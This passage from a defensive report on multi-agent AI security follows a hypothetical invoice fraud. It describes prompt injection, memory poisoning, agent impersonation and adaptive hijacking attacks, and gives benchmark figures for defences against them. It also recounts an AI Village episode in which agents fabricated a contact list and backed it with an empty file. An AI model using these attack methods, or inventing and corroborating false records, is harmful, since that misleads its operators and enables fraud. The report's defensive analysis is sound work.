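**threshold = median error + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD**

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an error and the median. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 3 and found detection stable for values between 2 and 4. The software flagged too many honest messages when *k* was lower and missed more attacks when it was higher.

The main tests used eight agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and covered prompt injection, tool attacks, memory poisoning and altered messages. The averages across four network layouts were:

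| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

SAIGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard was greatest for memory poisoning, where it cut attack success to 3.4%, compared with 39.7% for G-Safeguard. Their results for prompt injection were similar, at 8.5% for SAIGuard and 9.4% for G-Safeguard.

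On the PoisonRAG tasks, 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were malicious (precision), and it caught 99.0% of all malicious messages (recall). Without the simulation step, precision was 95.2% and recall was 96.7%. Most of the detection on these tasks therefore seems to come from comparing messages with normal ones, and the simulation adds a few percentage points.

Precision would probably be much lower at the invoice company, because attacks are rare there. Suppose its agents exchange 1,200 messages a week, one of them malicious, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Even if the detector caught every attack, the clerk would get about 12 false alarms for each real alarm.

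SAIGuard also depends on clean training data. If a false note is already in the case file when the company records its "normal" runs, the detector will learn to accept it. SAIGuard examines only text, so it could miss an instruction in a scanned invoice. When it flags a message between two agents as possibly altered, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. This works against a compromised router but would not stop Monday's attack, because the mail agent would read the same email and write the same false number.

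### Two specifications called ACS

Detectors and policy checks need a hook, which is a place in the agent's software where they can inspect an action and stop it. Two open projects from 2026 define standard hooks, and both use the initials ACS.

Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the Agent Control Standard, dates the public release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026 in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names two people from Zenity among the project's coordinators. The project has since moved to OWASP, which lists it under the GenAI Security Project on its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page.

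The Agent Control Standard defines the messages between an agent and a separate "Guardian Agent", which can permit, deny or modify each action. It has three main parts:

- Hooks let the guardian intervene while the agent is running.
- Traces record every step in two existing formats, OpenTelemetry for following a request through several programs and OCSF for security events.
- A live inventory, the Agent Bill of Materials, lists the agent's models, tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources, memory stores and the other agents it reaches over A2A.

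On Thursday, a hook could have held the register change for the clerk, the traces would show the change's route, and the inventory would show which memory stores to search. The project promises a "verifiable audit trail", but the two trace formats do not make a log tamper-evident by themselves, so the company should ask how the project detects tampering. The company should also test whether its version can block messages between agents, because a roadmap for the Agent Control Standard leaves deny and modify support in A2A and MCP to a later stage.

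The Agent Control Specification is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Its core is a policy file, called a manifest, that works with different agent frameworks. The specification defines eight points for checks: when the agent starts and shuts down, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each call to a model or a tool. At each point, a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. If a check itself fails, the action is meant to be blocked.

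Each Microsoft check is independent of the others, so the agent's software must include in its snapshot any information about earlier events that a policy needs. A rule against paying a recently changed account would work only if the snapshot included the change. None of the eight checkpoints is specifically for messages from other agents, so the company would have to check those messages as input or as the result of a tool call.

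A supplier that advertises "ACS support" could mean either project. A contract should give the full name and version.

### Containing the attack

On Thursday, the clerk should first suspend payments at the bank connector and ask the bank to recall the three transfers. The company should then copy the agents' memory and current context before restarting anything, because a restart may erase evidence.

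To separate a suspect agent from the rest of the system, a quarantine should block messages to and from the agent, its tool calls and its writes to shared memory. The company also needs to revoke the agent's credentials and any tokens derived from them. Cutting the agent's outgoing messages, as G-Safeguard does, isn't enough, because the agent would still receive confidential information. Even a payments agent with no links to other agents could still use its bank token.

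Deciding which agents to quarantine is harder. The mail agent read the malicious email, but the false number has since reached the orchestrator and the case file. Isolating the orchestrator would stop nearly all invoice processing. Shi and colleagues criticise isolation because losing a central agent disrupts the work most. The invoice company could accept the disruption for a few days while the clerk pays urgent invoices by hand.

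Meanwhile, the platform must not start new agents for the affected tasks. A new worker could read the case file or inherit the orchestrator's context, and keep using the attacker's account number under a clean identity. The ban must cover scheduled jobs and automatic restarts, which are easy to overlook because nobody requests them at the time.

If the company can't tell how far the attack has spread, it can shut down the whole system. The shutdown switch should be in the platform, out of the agents' reach. It should halt active tasks, hold queued messages, disable scheduled jobs and block the agents' credentials. The company needs to practise the shutdown beforehand, partly to find out what happens to a half-finished payment, because the system might pay the same invoice again after a restart.

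A shutdown switch is also a target, because anyone who can operate it can stop the company from paying its suppliers. Yang and colleagues warn that centralised control can improve visibility but also make a failure of the controlling system more damaging. They found little systematic evidence on such failures.

### Repairing what the attack changed

By Thursday evening, the attack has stopped spreading, but the false number is still in the register. As Yang and colleagues write, "containment is not recovery". Removing the source does not repair the memory, documents, credentials, delegated authority or newly started agents that the attack has already affected. The company has to find all of these, revoke the inherited authority, correct the stored information and confirm that the system is safe again.

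| What the attack affected | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier register | Restore the number that the supplier confirms by telephone | Confirm every other number changed since Monday |
| The case file, and summaries or plans based on it | Rebuild them from the original invoices | Trace everything derived from the email |
| Tokens and approvals issued for the affected tasks | Cancel them and issue new ones where needed | Present the old ones and confirm that every service rejects them |
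| Agents started since Monday | Stop those that inherited the false information | Compare the running agents with the inventory |
| The three payments | Ask the bank to return the money | Check the company's account |

Searching for the false account number would find some of the damage, but it would miss a note that reads "This supplier now confirms changes by email", which doesn't contain the account number but would help the next fraud succeed. Tracing the provenance graph would find that note if the log recorded who wrote it and what they had read.

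Restoring Sunday's backup is quicker, but it also deletes every legitimate note written since. The backup may be compromised too if the attacker sent an earlier email that nobody has noticed. An agent that has read the attacker's text should not help with the repair.

If the orchestrator sent confidential prices to another company's agent, the invoice company can only ask for their deletion.

Before restarting, the company should send Monday's email to a test copy of the repaired system and confirm that the register rejects the change. If the register accepts the account number again, the company has repaired the data but the same attack still works.

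Yang and colleagues find that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. The main measurements for G-Safeguard and SAIGuard, for example, cover attack success and completed tasks but not the repair of a poisoned memory. A company therefore has much better evidence for choosing a detector than for deciding when a damaged system is safe to restart.

### Limiting the influence of one bad agent

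Even after a careful repair, the company may be unsure whether any agent is still compromised. For some work, it can give the same subtask to several agents so that no single answer decides the outcome. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes a rule called SecMAS for choosing among the answers.

SecMAS converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity between every pair. With *m* agents, of which at most *f* are malicious, it scores each answer by adding up its similarity to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it, then selects the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and at most two malicious ones, each score depends on the six closest answers. Two colluding agents can submit similar answers, but each would still need five honest answers close to its own to score highly.

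The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Honest agents must be in the majority, and their answers must usually be close to the correct one. Formally, the probability that an honest answer has a cosine similarity above 1 − ε with the correct answer must exceed 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²). A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and a smaller σ means that honest answers vary less. Then, with probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−ε²/2σ²),

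**similarity of the chosen answer to the correct one > 1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1))**

For ten agents and *f* = 2, C² is about 10.2. The guaranteed similarity is then about 0.90 if ε is 0.01, but slightly below zero if ε is 0.1. The theorem is therefore informative only when honest agents agree very closely.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in a group of ten. Attacks, including ones adapted to SecMAS, succeeded in at most 2% of tasks in any field, compared with up to 100% against other selection rules. SecMAS became vulnerable when the researchers set *f* to 1 although two agents were malicious. They suggest choosing a high value, *m*/2 − 1, which barely reduced accuracy in their tests.

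The invoice company could not apply SecMAS to its two approvals for large payments, because the rule needs at least four agents to tolerate one malicious agent. SecMAS is also a poor way to choose an account number. Two sentences that differ only in the number may have almost the same embedding, so an answer containing a thief's account number could be very similar to the correct one. Software should compare account numbers digit by digit. SecMAS is better suited to questions that need a written judgement, such as whether a delivery report supports an invoice.

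Forged identities would let an attacker outnumber the honest agents. Suppose eight honest agents and two malicious ones answer a subtask, and the attacker registers seven more agents under different names. The attacker now controls nine of the 17 answers, and SecMAS may well choose one of them because they agree. Yang and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on the share of malicious participants depends on how a system admits, identifies and removes participants. The company should therefore fix the group before the task begins and limit how many agents each verified owner can contribute. Even then, the agents' agreement would be weak evidence if they all relied on the mail agent's summary of Monday's email.

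## Which controls interrupt which stages of an attack

After Monday's fraud, the invoice company can't adopt every control at once. To choose, it needs to know which step of an attack each control works at, and what the attacker can still do if that control fails. Three published sources link controls to attacks: MITRE's ATLAS, the survey by Yang and colleagues, and NIST's outline of an overlay for predictive AI. They have different purposes and sometimes put the same control at different steps.

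### Three published mappings

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) pairs mitigations (its word for controls) with attack techniques and gives a short reason for each pairing. For example, it pairs limits on an agent's permissions with misuse of the agent's tools, because those limits restrict what an attacker can do with a compromised agent. ATLAS links tactics (its word for attack stages) to techniques, not to mitigations, so finding the stages a control interrupts requires looking up the tactics of the techniques it is paired with.

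A link in ATLAS between a control and an attack technique means that the control is relevant, but it includes no test result or estimate of how well the control works. MITRE gives the same one-sentence reason for linking model alignment to five techniques, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive data. ATLAS lists logging as a mitigation for prompt injection because it can help identify unsafe prompts, even if it does so after they have worked. In an account of its Secure AI project, MITRE (2026) describes playbooks for re-enacting attacks, which could help test such links. One of the first scenarios is prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which is a simpler target than a chain of agents.

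Yang and colleagues worked from the research literature. They sorted published defences into four groups according to what each one controls, then listed the interaction points where each group can act. Leaving aside detection and intervention, which all four include, the groups cover these points:

- **Identity, policy and authority enforcement:** admission, message transfer and authority transfer.
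- **Trust and interaction structure**, meaning who can influence whom: message transfer and collective commitment.
- **Detection, attribution and containment:** all of them.
- **State, provenance and information-flow governance:** admission, message transfer, state propagation and authority transfer.

The amount of research behind each group varies. As representative evidence, the survey's table cites twelve established works on detection but only six each on identity and information flow, the fewest of any group. The invoice company would rely most on those two groups. A work counted as established if it had passed peer review or had at least ten citations.

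NIST's January outline lists related attacks by their identifiers in NIST's taxonomy, without giving reasons. These attacks include poisoning a model and extracting information about it, but not instructions passed from one agent to another. System partitioning, process isolation and provenance would matter more to the invoice company, but the outline lists them only as further candidates, without attack identifiers.

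### Where the mappings disagree

The clearest disagreement is over least privilege. NIST links it to two forms of poisoning, which places the control early in an attack, where denying write access to the training data prevents an attacker from corrupting it. MITRE links its version for privileged agents to later events, such as tool misuse, credential theft and data destruction. MITRE's reasons for these links all assume that an attacker has already compromised the agent.

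MITRE's placement is the useful one for the invoice company, because the malicious email reaches the mail agent whatever permissions that agent has. An auditor who relied on NIST's identifiers would put least privilege at the entry stage, where it would not stop the email.

The sources also differ on which stages separation interrupts. MITRE says segmenting an agent's components can keep a compromise from spreading, but links segmentation to tool misuse and the theft of data and credentials, not to prompt injection or memory poisoning. Yang and colleagues assign control over who can communicate with whom to the message transfer stage, and note that it can reduce propagation. Both positions are reasonable, since separation stops text on the links it removes but not on the ones the company has to keep.

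### The controls at each stage

No source uses exactly the six stages below. The first four correspond to interaction points in the survey, the fifth is the harm, and the sixth is what remains after the attack. None of the rows come from NIST's field, because its attacks target predictive models. The fourth column shows the gap that would remain in the invoice system.

| Stage | Control family | What it stops | What it leaves open | Source of the mapping |
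|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Identity enforcement and input validation | Agents without a recognised identity, malformed input and detectable injections | An ordinary-looking request in an email that the company has to read | Yang and colleagues; MITRE |
| Spread by message | Interaction structure and information-flow rules | Messages on unapproved routes, and data that the rules forbid on approved ones | False content whose origin the system has lost | Yang and colleagues |
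| Spread by shared memory | Memory hardening and provenance | Writes without permission, and entries without a recorded source | A false note from an agent that may write to the file | MITRE; Yang and colleagues |
| Use of delegated authority | Least privilege and authorization checks | Tool calls beyond an agent's permissions | A permitted call for the wrong purpose | MITRE; Yang and colleagues |
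| Final effect | Human approval | Actions that run automatically | An approval that nobody based on an independent check | MITRE |
| Persistence | Quarantine and rollback of memory | Continued use of poisoned records | Tokens, newly started agents and copies held elsewhere | MITRE |

MITRE links human approval to tool misuse in general and to the theft and destruction of data through tools. It does not link human approval to fraudulent payments, but the reason it gives for requiring approval, that confirmation prevents automatic execution, applies equally to them.

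Detection could appear in every row, since Yang and colleagues place it at every interaction point, but it interrupts the attack only if the alarm comes before the money is transferred.

The company will find the least guidance on protecting its case file, which is a form of shared memory. MITRE links at least twelve mitigations to tool misuse, but for memory poisoning it offers little beyond memory hardening and test attacks. It doesn't link memory hardening to the variant of memory poisoning confined to a single conversation thread. In the survey, all four groups of defences cover message transfer, but only two cover shared state.

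### A hijacked mail agent

Suppose an email sent in the cleaning firm's name contains hidden text that leads the mail agent to report a new account number as "already verified".

Input validation at entry is the first control that could stop this attack, by detecting the hidden text. MITRE recommends running this validation outside the agent, which makes sense because a hijacked agent can't be relied on to check itself. If the validator misses the text, the false claim goes into the summary and on to the orchestrator.

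The summary's format might stop the attack there: if the company allows only an invoice number, an amount and a due date, the summary has no field for the account number. But genuine invoices show account numbers, so the company may well have kept a field for them. An information-flow rule could still mark the number as unverified, whatever the mail agent wrote about it. If the system loses that mark, the orchestrator saves the number in the case file and gives the payments agent a task.

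The next two controls do little here because the orchestrator is allowed to write to the case file and the payments agent is allowed to update the supplier register.

That leaves the approval rule in the register's software, which rejects any new account number until the clerk has telephoned the supplier. It is the first control on this route that works even if no one recognises the attack. But the payments agent can also read the case file, and if the bank connector accepts any account number in a payment request, the agent can pay the attacker without any change to the register. To prevent this, the connector should ignore the number in the request and look up the supplier's number in the register.

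### A false supplier's agent

In this case, a stranger sets up an agent under the cleaning firm's name and asks the orchestrator over A2A to use a new account.

The identity check at entry is the first control that could stop the attack. The stranger can't sign the request with the cleaning firm's key, so the orchestrator's software rejects it before any model reads it.

The check fails if a thief has copied the real firm's private key, or if an employee stored the impostor's key by mistake. The later identity checks then fail too, because the message has a valid signature and the log names the cleaning firm. For stolen credentials, MITRE's suggestions include monitoring for misuse of valid accounts and for unusual activity with replayed tokens, but a single request for a change of account would probably not look unusual.

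The request can still fail at the next stage if the orchestrator accepts only "confirmed" or "rejected" from suppliers' agents. The impostor would then have to persuade the clerk. MITRE's advice on training people to resist synthetic voices includes checking sensitive requests through an independent channel, such as a known call-back number. The clerk needs to place the call, because a criminal who has stolen the firm's key may also phone with an imitation of the supplier's voice, and a clerk who treats an incoming call as confirmation would approve the attacker's account.

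### Path closure

The hijack shows that a control can work perfectly and still leave the company exposed. Yang and colleagues distinguish local protection, which blocks one step, from path closure, which leaves no route to the harm. They state that their table shows where a control may interrupt a path, but not whether it closes every route.

A company can check for closure by starting from the harm and working backwards. For the invoice company, the harm is a payment to an account that nobody has verified. There are at least five ways to get there:

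| Route | Does the register's approval rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| The payments agent changes the register and then pays | Yes |
| The payments agent takes a number from the case file and sends it to the bank | Only if the connector looks up the number in the register |
| The orchestrator puts the number in a spreadsheet that staff import into the bank's website | No |
| A thief uses the payments agent's bank token from another computer | No |
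| The clerk approves the number because it matches the email | No |

An auditor could truthfully mark "use of delegated authority" as covered on the strength of the first row alone.

A control closer to the harm usually blocks more attack routes. If the bank paid only accounts on an approved list that no agent could edit, the first four routes would fail. The fifth would still work, because the clerk would add the attacker's account to the list.

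Yang and colleagues suggest describing a defence by the path it targets, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what has to be trusted for it to work, and what the company can recover if it fails. This description is more informative than a filled cell in a table. The bank's list applies to every payment from the account. It checks only the account number, before the money leaves, and relies on whoever edits the list being trustworthy. It does nothing to recover a payment that has gone through.

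Broad mappings can make coverage look better than it is. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) lists 33 NIST controls for agent systems and counts 463 ATT&CK techniques that they address, or about 14 per control. The controls it chooses for communication between agents are sensible, and useful while NIST has no overlay for agent systems. They include AC-04 (information flow), AC-05 (separation of duties), IA-04 (identifier management) and AU-03 (content of audit records). But the invoice company could apply AC-04 to every message between its agents, overlook the spreadsheet, and still count the same techniques as addressed.

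### Layers that fail together

Adding controls stops more attacks only if the new controls catch attacks that the existing ones miss. Suppose three controls each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

Controls that use language models are particularly likely to fail together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure covers wrong answers in general, not successful attacks, but it is a good reason to doubt that a second model will catch what the first missed. Reid and colleagues also describe a study in which agents later in a pipeline corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

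Using models from different companies helps only partly, because they can all still trust the same shared folder. This happened without an attacker in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared folder. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

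Controls in ordinary software can share a weakness too. Reid and colleagues use the term "foundational control" for infrastructure that other controls depend on, such as identity and logging. If one server issues the invoice company's tokens, decides what each agent may do and supplies the names in the log, an attacker who controls that server can defeat least privilege, the authorization checks and the investigation afterwards.

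Stopping both the hijack and the impersonation depended on the clerk's phone call. If the supplier's phone number is in the register, which the payments agent can edit, an attacker could change the phone number first and the account number a week later. The clerk would then reach the attacker even when following the procedure exactly. The company should keep suppliers' phone numbers somewhere no agent can write to.

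### Who can apply each control

Some of these controls are outside the invoice company's reach. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or which a mediating party sets.
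- In **open environments**, no central authority exists, although organisations may adopt shared standards voluntarily.

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to operate, not on its technical skill. The invoice company leaves the first tier when it connects the orchestrator to the supplier's agent. Running an agent on a vendor's model doesn't move it out of that tier, because the company and the vendor are deploying one agent together.

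Reid and colleagues leave controls in the first tier to the organisation that deploys the agents. In the second tier, it shares them with the federation, and in the third it depends partly on collective action. Applied to the six stages, this gives roughly the following division:

| Stage | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The company issues every identity | Members agree who may join and who issues identities | The company verifies each stranger or refuses the connection |
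| Spread by message | The company sets every route and format | Members agree on formats, and each checks what it receives | The company controls only what it sends and accepts |
| Spread by shared memory | The company governs every store | Members need joint rules for any common store | The company can keep strangers out of its own memory |
| Use of delegated authority | The company can narrow or cancel any permission | Members have to honour one another's limits and cancellations | The company can limit only its own agents |
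| Final effect | The company approves its own payments | The company approves its own payments | The company approves its own payments |
| Persistence | The company repairs every record | Members need a duty to report and repair | The company repairs only its own records |

A contract with the cleaning firm could create a small federation with agreed keys, agreed message formats and a duty to report a compromise. If the company later let any supplier's agent contact the orchestrator without a contract, those connections would fall into the third tier, and the company would lose most of those protections.

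Unlike the other controls, approval before payment works regardless of who governs the other agent, because the company owns the bank account. It is therefore a sensible control to strengthen first when a company deals with agents it doesn't govern. It doesn't protect confidential information, which the company can't recall once it has been sent, so the company also needs to check outgoing messages.

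## Measuring whether controls stop attacks

Mapping controls to attack stages gives the invoice company a list of candidate controls, but not the number of attacks each would stop. Measuring that requires attacking a system with and without the control and counting how many attacks succeed. Even then, two careful teams can run the same attack on the same agents and publish quite different success rates.

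### The parts of an experiment

Suppose the company is considering a filter that checks emails before the mail agent reads them. To test it, the company needs a copy of its whole system, with the same models, instructions and connections but a bank interface that moves no money.

The test then has to specify the attacker's position and knowledge. In Monday's fraud, the attacker could send emails but controlled no agent. A test that also let the attacker edit the case file would measure defenses against a different attack. Knowledge matters because an attacker who knows about the filter can write emails to get around it.

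The test also needs some harmless work, such as forty genuine invoices to pay, because otherwise a filter that deleted every email would get a perfect score.

Researchers next need a way to tell whether the attack succeeded. Software can check whether the test bank received an order for the attacker's account. It can't easily check whether an agent treated a false claim as true, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge, which makes mistakes too.

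Finally, the company runs the system in four conditions:

| | Genuine emails only | Genuine and malicious emails |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the filter** | Normal performance | How often the attack works unaided |
| **With the filter** | Lost work, delay and false alarms | How often the attack still works, and whether the genuine invoices still get paid |

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures that fit this table. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Utility under attack is the share of those runs in which it completes the user's task. Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which it completes the user's task.

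The results of attacking a system with the filter on mean little unless the system is also attacked with it off. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-CaMeL experiment even with no defence, so those runs could not show that the defence helped.

Each condition also needs many runs, since the same agents may respond differently to the same email. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) recommends averaging over this variation. If none of 20 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

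### Three success rates from the same runs

The numbers in this example are invented. The company runs its test system ten times without the filter and sends four malicious emails in each run. In six of the runs, two of the four emails get the attacker's account number into the mail agent's summary. The orchestrator passes the number on in four of those runs, and the payments agent uses it in two.

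| Rate | What counts as a success | Successes | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per message | A malicious email gets the number into the summary | 12 | 40 emails | 30% |
| Per agent | An agent passes on or uses the number | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 | 3 agents in 10 runs = 30 | 40% |
| Per run | The test bank pays the attacker | 2 | 10 runs | 20% |

All three rates are correct, but only the last one measures lost money. Suppose the filter stops one of the two successful emails in each of the six runs. The per-message rate halves to 15%, but if the remaining email is enough to mislead the agents, the company loses as many payments as before. The register's approval rule, by contrast, could cut the per-run rate to zero even if just as many false numbers reached the summaries.

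Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen computed their own attack success rate, but they used different units and counted different events as successes, so a 60% rate in one study can't be compared with a 60% rate in another. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run attack success rate", and stating exactly which event counts as a success.

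### A2ASecBench

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on agents that communicate over A2A. They built the test system from the A2A project's sample code. A host agent passed a user's requests to three remote agents. The system had separate versions for travel, healthcare and finance, and its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used product for filtering what goes into and comes out of a language model. The ranges cover the three versions of the system:

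| Attack | What counts as a success | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | A model fails to pick the genuine card from among 11 | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | The system fails to notice that an agent has abilities missing from its card | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Tasks waiting for input pile up until service suffers | 100% | 85–91% |
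| Cycle overflow | Agents keep passing a task around until time runs out | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | An agent fetches something from an internal address and returns it | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | A document containing a marked script reaches the client agent | 100% | 91–94% |

The spoofing test is the most relevant to impersonation. Its result averages Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Newer models have since superseded all five. With ten fake cards and one genuine one, random guessing would pick a fake 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance.

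In the test, however, models had to recognise a genuine card by reading it, without checking its signature. The result is a good reason not to let a model decide whether a card is genuine, but it isn't evidence that signature checks fail.

Some of the 100% rates also include attacks that may have caused no harm. The script test counted an attack as successful if a marker reached the client agent, whether or not the script ran in anyone's browser. The guardrail sat between the user and the system, where it could not inspect messages between agents. A guardrail at the host agent's connections might work better.

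### ACIARena

*ACIARena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six well-known multi-agent systems on a benchmark of 1,356 cases. Each case pairs a task in mathematics, coding, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacker can tamper with one agent's inputs, role description or outgoing messages to hijack the system, disrupt its work or steal information.

On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, hijacking succeeded every time against MetaGPT and LLM Debate, 48% of the time against AgentVerse, and 20% of the time against CAMEL. When nobody attacked it, CAMEL solved only 14% of the coding tasks, while the other five systems solved between 51% and 58%. An and colleagues conclude that hijacking may have succeeded less often against CAMEL simply because CAMEL failed to carry out the attacker's instructions, as it did with many ordinary tasks.

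The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which are now out of date. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest attack success rates, even though GPT-4o is a larger model.

The benchmark also tests defences. These are the results for MetaGPT on coding tasks:

| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
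| Sandwich, which repeats the user's task after untrusted text | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AGrail, an agent that runs security checks | 6.7% | 11.7% | 96.9% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 42.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel, which cuts each agent's context to what the task needs | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

The sandwich defence nearly eliminated hijacking but made theft more likely. An and colleagues explain that the theft attacks hide their goal inside the legitimate task, so when the defence repeats the task, it repeats the attack too. Researchers who tested only hijacking would have recommended this defence without reservation.

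AGrail stopped most hijacking too, but it left MetaGPT able to do almost no coding. This probably explains the 96.9% figure for disruption, since there was little work left to disrupt. G-Safeguard did much worse than in its developers' own tests, where the agents had identical roles and decided answers by majority vote.

An and colleagues developed ACI-Sentinel and tested it on their own attacks. It was less effective elsewhere, and in AgentVerse disruption succeeded more often with it (73.8%) than without it (60.4%). The figures for tasks solved have margins of up to about ten percentage points, so small differences in that column mean little.

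### From a breach to a consequence

An attack can get past one agent and still fail because a later agent checks the claim. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured both steps in *Agent-Canary-Mas*. They wrote 975 pairs of tasks for A2A and two other systems for connecting agents, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The tasks in each pair have the same goal, roles, tools and starting records, and differ only in one thing that a malicious participant controls.

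One of the finance tasks resembles the invoice system. A coordinator needs to know whether someone has approved a batch of payments, and a payment agent will prepare or hold the batch depending on the answer. A malicious participant changes its own public description so that the coordinator will choose it as the source for that answer. The attack succeeds locally if the coordinator chooses it, but has a consequence only if the payment agent then makes the wrong decision.

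Liu and colleagues ran every pair on MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. These are much newer models than those in the other two benchmarks, although OpenAI has already superseded GPT-5.6. Three of the fifteen combinations of protocol and attack show how far the two rates can diverge:

| Protocol and attack | Local success | Share of local successes with a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, false identity | 98–100% | 85–88% |
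| ANP, content with no authority behind it | 89–97% | 7–19% |
| BCS, misrouted messages | 48–67% | 100% |

Every misrouted message that got through on BCS changed the outcome, while later agents neutralised most of the false content on ANP. A company that measured only local success would miss this difference and worry most about the first two rows and least about the third.

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority to be used in the way an agent is about to use it. On 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced local success from 86.1% to 53.8%. The share of those successes with a consequence fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The company would need both rates, because the second covers only attacks that succeeded locally.

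The guard's remaining failures matter more here than its average performance, because although it halved the success rate of misrouting attacks on ANP, every attack that still got through had a consequence. The judge in these experiments ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have overlooked some of their mistakes.

### What 44 evaluations leave out

These three benchmarks are more informative than most. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of the wider field, found that ten of its 11 benchmarks test single agents. The audit by Yang and colleagues covers only multi-agent work, and even there the comparisons are often missing:

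| What an evaluation could do | Works where it applies | Works that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a single agent, when the effect can also occur in one | 21 | 6 |
| Vary the relation between agents, when the effect exists only between them | 36 | 12 |
| Let the group of agents change during a run | 44 | 2 |
| Record which events depended on which, when full traces exist | 20 | 1 |

Many of the 44 works also omit basic facts. Only 32 give information about the models, and only 18 give the exact number of agents.

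The last row of the table matters to anyone choosing which control to buy, because a full trace without a provenance graph doesn't show which events led to the harm. Yang and colleagues recorded only one of the 20 full-trace works, Agent-BOM, as reporting an explicit graph of the links between events.

Liu and colleagues tested how much these links help identify the agent responsible for a harmful run. They gave a language model two sets of records from the same runs and asked it to name the agent. With only the protocols' own logs, its F1 score was 29.7%. With added records of who was selected, who used the message and what followed, the score was 95.5%. For A2A alone, it rose from 20% to 100%. The invoice company could run the same test on its own logs before an incident occurs.

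The fixed groups of agents matter most for impersonation. In 42 of the 44 works, the experimenter decides which agents belong to the system before the run begins. The other two let the system start some new agents, but only under one administrator. A false supplier's agent usually has its chance to deceive the system as it joins, when someone registers it, fetches its card or stores its key. Experimenters who start the run after that point are assuming that the identity check worked.

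A2ASecBench and *Agent-Canary-Mas* come closer because both test how agents choose a partner. Neither tests an attack with a stolen key, which Liu and colleagues exclude, so the invoice company would have to measure this itself. It could present its orchestrator with a mix of genuine suppliers, lookalikes, and agents using expired certificates or copied keys, then count how many false agents it accepts and how many genuine ones it rejects. It should also revoke a key during the test and measure how long the orchestrator keeps accepting it.

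### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Most benchmarks are lists of attacks written in advance. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops every attack on the list, but it may then stop little else. Real attackers notice when an email fails and write a different one. An adaptive attack imitates this by letting the attacker study the defence and revise the attack.

Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes January 2025 tests of a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, Slack and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team that included attackers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks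 for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The team tested on tasks it had not used for development, so the increase did not come from tailoring the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is out of date, so the 81% figure does not apply to current models. But both measurements used the same model, and the first alone would have made it seem fairly safe.

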